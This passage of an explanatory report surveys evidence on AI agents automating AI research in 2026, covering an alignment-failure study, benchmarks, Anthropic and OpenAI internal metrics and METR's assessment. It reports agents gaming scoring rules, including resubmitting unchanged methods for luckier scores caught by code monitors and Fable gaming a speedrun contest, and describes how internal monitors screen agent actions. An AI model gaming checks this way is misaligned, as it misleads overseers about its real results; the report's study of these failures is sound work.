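The third test used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had a very different outcome. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. Chen worked on the study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Kirchner works. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

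For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method, which it cannot change once results arrive.
3. Two monitoring programs, both language models, check the code. They reject methods that use test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or differ from the written description.
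4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The score combines three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, it measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The total is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 50%, whereas closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%. If the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, the total is zero. A method is disqualified if the trained model becomes significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

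The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods did better than the original models in almost every setting.

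Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could correct themselves repeatedly. The scoring makes this a serious disadvantage for the researchers. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero, and a single trial run might have shown the researcher what to fix. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation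 of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. Researchers at leading developers might also have had stronger ideas.

An agent used about $4 of model time per hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 per hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding processor time, and one researcher working a full eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

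In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit directly, which probably raised the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. But the experiment is closer to how a developer might use AI to build a successor than most work on small models is.

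### Why the results differed

The same model powered the failed NeurIPS projects and the successful alignment work, so the difference must lie mainly in the tasks.

| | InnovationEval | Unpublished NeurIPS questions | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A new training technique | An answer to an open question | Less of a specified bad behaviour |
| Standard to beat | A strong existing technique | A leading conference's bar | The same model before the extra training |
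| Did the work have to be new? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feedback during the work | Benchmark scores | Reviews by AI | Scores from a separate program |
| Result | 15% of SDPO's gain | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten failures |

Much of the gap comes from how the studies treated novelty. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on published work. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's borrowed improvement, which Owen and Bye discounted, would have counted in full in the alignment study. Finding which known method works on a particular problem is useful research, and AI developers probably do a lot of it, but it doesn't show that agents can invent a new method like DPO.

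Being able to repeat experiments quickly also helped. An alignment method took half an hour to run on one processor, while a typical run in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four processors, or 24 processor-hours. The agents in InnovationEval had the budget for about 125 runs of that size, not far below the 150 or so methods tried for each alignment failure, but they would have waited much longer for each result.

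Quick scoring is useful only if people can trust the scores. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier in the shortest time. Fable found a real improvement that cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not managed this. Fable also gamed the rules, both knowingly and unknowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to separate the real gains from the gaming. In the alignment study, the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

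The company Prime Intellect ran a similar speedrun for 18 models, some for as long as eight days. It too values the tight feedback, but it is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work in real model training.

FrontierML, a newer benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released on 19 November 2026, gives agents 12 hours for each of 25 open machine learning problems. Agents must work out how to measure their own progress, and a hidden test then grades the result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that none of five leading models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 0.523 on the benchmark's own scale. Synthetic Sciences chose both the scale and the high-performance level, so the models' failure to reach that level is hard to compare with human performance. The benchmark is still a useful complement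 to the alignment study, because deciding what to measure is part of the task.

Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated work on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. Success on ten well-measured failures does little to address this concern.

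### Research taste and how to measure it

The rejected papers failed mostly for lack of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into a conclusion. A more precise measurement would help, because each might need a different remedy.

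One way to measure taste is to have a model predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed experiments would succeed and a laboratory can run only 20. Picking at random would find two successes on average. If the model's top 20 contained six, it would have saved the laboratory 40 experiments, because finding six at random would take 60 on average. Experienced researchers could rank the same list for comparison. The list should include unpublished failures, because one drawn from papers would contain mostly successes. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to make such predictions. They also suggest improving how agents decide when to stop an experiment early and how they judge which short tests predict the results of long ones.

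Another way is to test whether better directions lead to better results. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the starting point matters little when agents can test 150 methods and have all read the same literature. A bad first choice would matter far more in a project that allows only two or three large experiments.

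Taste also includes recognising good work, and models may be better at this than at producing it. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS projects noticed many of the right problems, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would mix strong and weak papers. If a model could reliably judge research, developers could use its judgements as a reward to train other models to do better research. However, *ResearchGym* (2026) warns that agents can impress AI judges with superficial novelty, and that such judgements are a poor guide to whether an idea works in practice.

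Tests on ordinary research work measure research judgement together with other skills. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects, by the standards the organisation applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In a follow-up on 17 November, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. The 65% average also covers work such as graphic design, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor research judgement.

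## What developers report about their own research, 2026

Outside tests cover a handful of projects, while AI developers can watch their own staff give agents thousands of real tasks. Developers' records are therefore the most direct evidence of how much research AI now does, but developers choose what to count and publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

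### Code at Anthropic

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%. Anthropic notes that its leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The remaining merged code includes lines written by people, lines generated automatically by other programs, and some of Claude's work that the company's attribution method misses.

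The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than in 2024, so much of the code not credited to Claude was probably machine-generated too.

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Merged code has passed a review, which should keep out the worst code, but some of what remains is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one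 class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes are useful but did not save four years of work.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes Anthropic's conclusion that overall progress would double only if the uplift were about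 ten times larger. Its author guesses that making research staff five times as fast would be enough.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

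The test uses the same starting code and correctness checks each time, so it is good for comparing one model with the next. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve, working on a kernel that experts had already tuned, shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The human figure of 4 times is also for a working day or less, and a researcher with a week might achieve a much larger speed-up.

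Another Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gave Claude more freedom. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that people may face when they have to train AI more capable than themselves. The floor was the score that the weak supervisor reached on its own, and the ceiling was the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The result was the fraction of the gap that a method recovered:

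(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. In the later study of ten alignment failures, agents also did well with a fixed score and many attempts.

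### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement too. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It gave several Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which had been shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

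Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The selection of moments favours Claude, because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that both percentages hold for the same model and that a fraction *w* of a researcher's decisions are of the bad kind. The model's suggestion would then be better in a share of

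0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of all decisions, which passes one half only when *w* is above 68%. Anthropic's researchers surely do not go wrong in two thirds of their decisions, so following the model every time would make most sessions worse. A researcher who is stuck, however, could gain a lot by asking for a suggestion.

Using Claude as the judge is a weakness, and the second set of moments only partly removes it. The models lost most of the comparisons in that set, so the judge does not simply rate text written by Claude higher. But it might still make the same mistakes as the models about which directions are promising.

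Anthropic also has Claude judge whether coding sessions succeed, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions met that standard in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

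### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic presents the index as one of three kinds of data that would let the public follow AI development, along with data on the oversight of agents and on the use of computing power. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would work without people, even when finding the problem or deploying the solution.

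Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% of it without leading. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on its internal records, including Slack messages, and had Claude models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Relying on written records could also bias the result, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher may drop an idea without recording the decision. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people grade a random sample of the work without seeing Claude's ratings.

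Steady improvement could produce the rise from 1% to 26% without any sudden acceleration, because the index measures how much work has crossed a threshold. If the extent to which AI can do different tasks follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves towards AL4 at a constant speed, then a rise from 1% of tasks in February to 26% in August would lead to about 85% by the following February. Real work may not follow a bell curve, so this is not a forecast. A share of this kind tends to rise slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, and its steepest stretch is a poor measure of the speed of the underlying progress.

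At AL4 a person supervises, and Anthropic's figures give some idea of what that can involve. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, too many for anyone to read everything they did. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Engineers also supervise the agents they start themselves.

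### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time.

The November report put agent time at 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account whose title means "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own". Infobae adds that these are calendar days and that the rise began in May. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, the measure used in August, when the figure was 3.1. It is also equivalent to almost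 two agents running around the clock for each researcher, on average. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

The amount of human work an agent can do in an hour varies. An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person an afternoon, or work all night on an approach that a researcher would have dropped immediately. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

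OpenAI's spending figures, calculated at the prices it charges outside customers, have risen even faster. The July figure in the table comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* ("OpenAI reveals how much its researchers spend on AI agents for programming"). The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, and the September and October figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

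| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | not given |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

OpenAI does not pay these prices for its own models, and the totals rise whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if their usage stays the same. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, $2,400 would buy at most 48 million tokens, far more text than a researcher could read in a month. Most of what the agents write can therefore affect the research only through the final code, results and summaries.

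Shipped code has grown much more slowly than the agents' output. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the agents' output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, while the amount of code shipped per contributor was several times its level before 2025. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its researchers had much more computing power than in 2025.

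A better sign that agents are replacing human effort is that researchers are asking colleagues for help less often. In the channel where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help, daily requests have more than halved since January, and the company knows of no other channel run by people that now handles them. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has dropped its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Researchers who go to an agent instead of a colleague presumably find that it solves their problem.

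OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff would do as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person would be doing about 1.7 times as much. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it rests on answers to a hypothetical question. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

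### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

Success rates are a more direct measure of how much research work agents can do. OpenAI has an agent read the records of its researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and decide whether the task succeeded. Using this method, OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

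Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain some of the increase. In a hypothetical example, agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. In March, researchers delegate 26 routine tasks and 74 unusual ones, and the overall success rate is 23%. By October, they have learned what the agents are good at, so they delegate 72 routine tasks and 28 unusual ones, and the rate rises to 46%.

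The bias could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work than before. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks from March with October's agents would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

Unclear results are another source of error, because OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 46%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Even a clear success can mislead, because some finished assignments contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct.

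The agents succeeded on their own in 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but in only 35% of requests to launch a training run. iXBT reports a rate of 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. That low rate matters for model design because the next model can learn to cheat by exploiting a loophole in its environment. The lowest rate, 25%, was for code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

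These rates multiply when one task depends on another. An agent that had to launch a run, monitor it and then analyse the result would complete all three steps unaided in about 16% of cases, assuming that the steps are independent and that these averages apply. Agents succeed at the analysis step 58% of the time. This is one reason why agents can be very useful to a researcher and still fail at a whole project.

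Agents that usually fail can still bring a large benefit when people can test their results. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to improve its serving software and cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Agents fail three times out of four on this kind of code. The failures use some computing and some of an engineer's time, but OpenAI can keep a successful change for as long as it uses the software. Because the claim is only that the model "helped", it is unclear how much of the saving the engineers would have found without it.

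In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The September success rates include tasks with human help, while the November rates include only tasks that agents completed alone, so the two are not directly comparable. Both are also hard to compare with Anthropic's 76% for open-ended sessions, because the companies sort tasks differently and each uses its own AI as the judge.

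### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

OpenAI said in September that it had built its research intern, a system for well-defined tasks of up to a few days' work. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows human help, so a moderate number of successful examples would meet it, and OpenAI very probably has them. The agents that worked for six days on the unpublished NeurIPS questions did far more than a few days' engineering, although their papers failed.

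The longest tasks in OpenAI's November summary take four to eight hours, and its agents completed about a third of those without help, a month after the company declared the goal met. These figures do not support a stronger reading, in which a researcher could hand over several days of work and expect to get it back finished. Human interns need help too, and the comparison would be fairer if OpenAI published how often its junior staff finish similar tasks without any. No outside group has confirmed OpenAI's claim.

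### Who supplied the ideas for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was the first model in whose training earlier models had "played a substantial role", according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch. Language models had already been writing and grading training data for years, so the claim must refer to something more. The November report gives a better idea of what the earlier models did, because OpenAI asked the researchers who built Astra where its core ideas had come from.

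GPT-6 Astra's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named, though models had helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, Infobae says that pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but had only begun to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

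The second researcher's account shows that credit is hard to divide. If an idea works only after the agent changes it, a count of ideas could reasonably credit either the researcher or the agent. People may also remember their own part better, and counting only "core" ideas leaves out the many small repairs and choices of settings that Anthropic considers the larger part of progress. These recollections come from a small group at one company, but its members are the people best placed to know, and their accounts fit the results of the NeurIPS projects.

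The same researchers thought people were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before they scale anything up. One pretraining researcher believed he knew better than the agents which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

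### Google and MiniMax

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. This is close to Anthropic's 80%, but Google's code runs products from search to maps, and only a small part of it is for AI research. AI works with little human interaction on a much smaller share of Google's code changes, so most of the 75% is closer to AL3, where an engineer closely directs the work, than to AL4.

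MiniMax's claim that M2.7 took part in its own development rests on rounds in which an internal version of the model revised an agent's harness. Each round involved most phases of research, but a score made it easy to decide whether to keep a change, and people had set the project's goal. The rounds are better evidence that a model can carry out such rounds than that it can direct a laboratory's research.

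### The figures by phase of research

In August, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring runs also grew markedly, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Token counts exaggerate the difference between coding and planning, because writing a program takes thousands of tokens and choosing between two projects may take a sentence. Even if AI made all of a laboratory's decisions, planning would probably be a small part of the AI's output.

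In the Build phase, AI writes most of the code but completes well under half of the tasks alone. Both can be true, even within one company, because an engineer may ask an agent to revise a change five times before accepting it, and every line still counts as the agent's. The table's success rates come from OpenAI, mostly for August to October 2026, and count only tasks that agents completed on their own.

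| Phase | What the developers report | How much AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | People set priorities and decide what to scale up at OpenAI; high-level planning is a minimal part of agents' output | Little |
| Design | People supplied all the core pretraining ideas named for GPT-6 Astra, and Codex helped with some for GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude's next step beat the researcher's in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone wrong and about 20% where the researcher had chosen well | Little, but more than a year ago |
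| Build | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and AI 75% of Google's new code; success rates of 43% for research infrastructure, 29% for training and test environments and 25% for serving code | Most of the writing, often with human correction |
| Run | Success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them | Much of the monitoring, less of the launching |
| Analyze | A success rate of 58% | Much, with people judging which results to trust |
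| Communicate | A success rate of 69% | Much of the routine work |

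## Whether AI is speeding up AI progress: the evidence of autumn 2026

Developers' records show how much of the work AI does, but not how much sooner the next model arrives because of it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Both estimates can be right, though a twelvefold gain for researchers seems hard to reconcile with a doubling for the company.

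### How a twelvefold gain can produce a doubling

Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile a twelvefold speed-up for researchers with a doubling of the overall pace. It holds that the steps AI does not speed up limit the gain for the whole. If AI does half of a 100-hour job 8 times as fast, the job takes 50 + 6.25 hours, so the whole goes 1.8 times as fast. For a twelvefold gain to double the overall pace, AI has to speed up about 55% of the work. The other 45% would be training runs and experiments that take as long as before. If so, raising the researchers' speed-up from 12 to 24 would lift Anthropic's overall figure only from 2.0 to 2.1.

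In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds a similar match using a different method. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. She starts from "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve only the methods. If methods and computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

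Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

speed of improving methods = √(labour × experiment compute).

This is a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics. If only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and each new improvement then takes more work. She means that every researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing done in one, which is more than a team of ten people would achieve in a day.

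In the same calculation using the staff's answers, a twelvefold gain in labour makes methods improve √12, or about 3.5, times as fast, and total progress (1 + 3.5)/2, or about 2.2, times as fast. The two calculations give similar results for the present, but if labour went from 12 to 24 times its old speed, overall progress would be 2.1 times the old pace under Amdahl's law and nearly 3 times under Cotra's formula, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

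Cotra finds her figure of 10 surprisingly close to the staff's 12, though she calls her own very uncertain. The staff's figure is also uncertain, because it came from informal polls and interviews.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took about 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

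The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR repeated it later that year with newer ones. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. But many developers would no longer submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger and decided to change the experiment's design.

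Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the first one. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May 2026, participants estimated that AI had made them about 3 times as fast (the median answer) but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The two figures differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than the other participants. Also in May, METR judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

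Output counts depend less on memory. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code. He assumed that code and all other work matter equally and that AI speeds up only the code, so the Cobb–Douglas formula gives a gain of √8, or 2.8 times. That is higher than the 1.8 from Amdahl's law because the formula allows for researchers writing more code when coding gets faster, instead of finishing the same amount early.

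The result depends heavily on what the extra code is worth. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 and the gain in research to 2.1 times. One of Kwa's colleagues thought that also removing low-value code could leave about 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the gain about 1.6. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5. These estimates describe spring 2026, when Anthropic's best models were weaker than those behind the twelvefold estimate.

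### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment drew on much more than surveys. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. Extracts quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz list the data they saw:

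- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become
- training compute in each area, staff numbers and the amount spent on running agents
- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and internal documents on research that agents had done by themselves.

Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

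METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that some of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

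Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the speed-up is real. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and it alone decided which evidence for its rapid progress outsiders could examine. A second independent group with access to the full report could check METR's reasoning without revealing those details to rivals.

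### The index behind the estimate

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI built the ECI because no single benchmark lasts long enough to compare old models with new ones. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same idea for an index of mathematics questions, in which a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

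*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it for the mathematics index by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

If a question has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model at 140 answers it correctly half the time and a model at 150 does so 73% of the time. The chance is 88% at 160 and 95% at 170, so the same ten-point gap makes much less difference there. Once most questions in an index are this easy for the newest models, a little noise can change those models' scores a lot. Bot Mutiny reports that METR described Anthropic's benchmarks as increasingly saturated.

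Since October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, describes the same speedup by saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

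"Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points per year, and whether a point at 170 represents as much progress as one at 140 depends partly on how the index was built. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* offers a rule of thumb for interpreting the points, which is that five points on the ECI correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's index, 15 points a year means the time horizon doubles every four months, and 29 points a year means it doubles about every two. But nobody can test the rule properly at the top of the scale, because METR lacks tasks that are long enough.

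Overall, METR thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the index's confidence interval because it also covers doubts about the index itself. NDTV reports that METR's team disagreed, though most people on the project accepted the doubling.

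### What METR credits to AI

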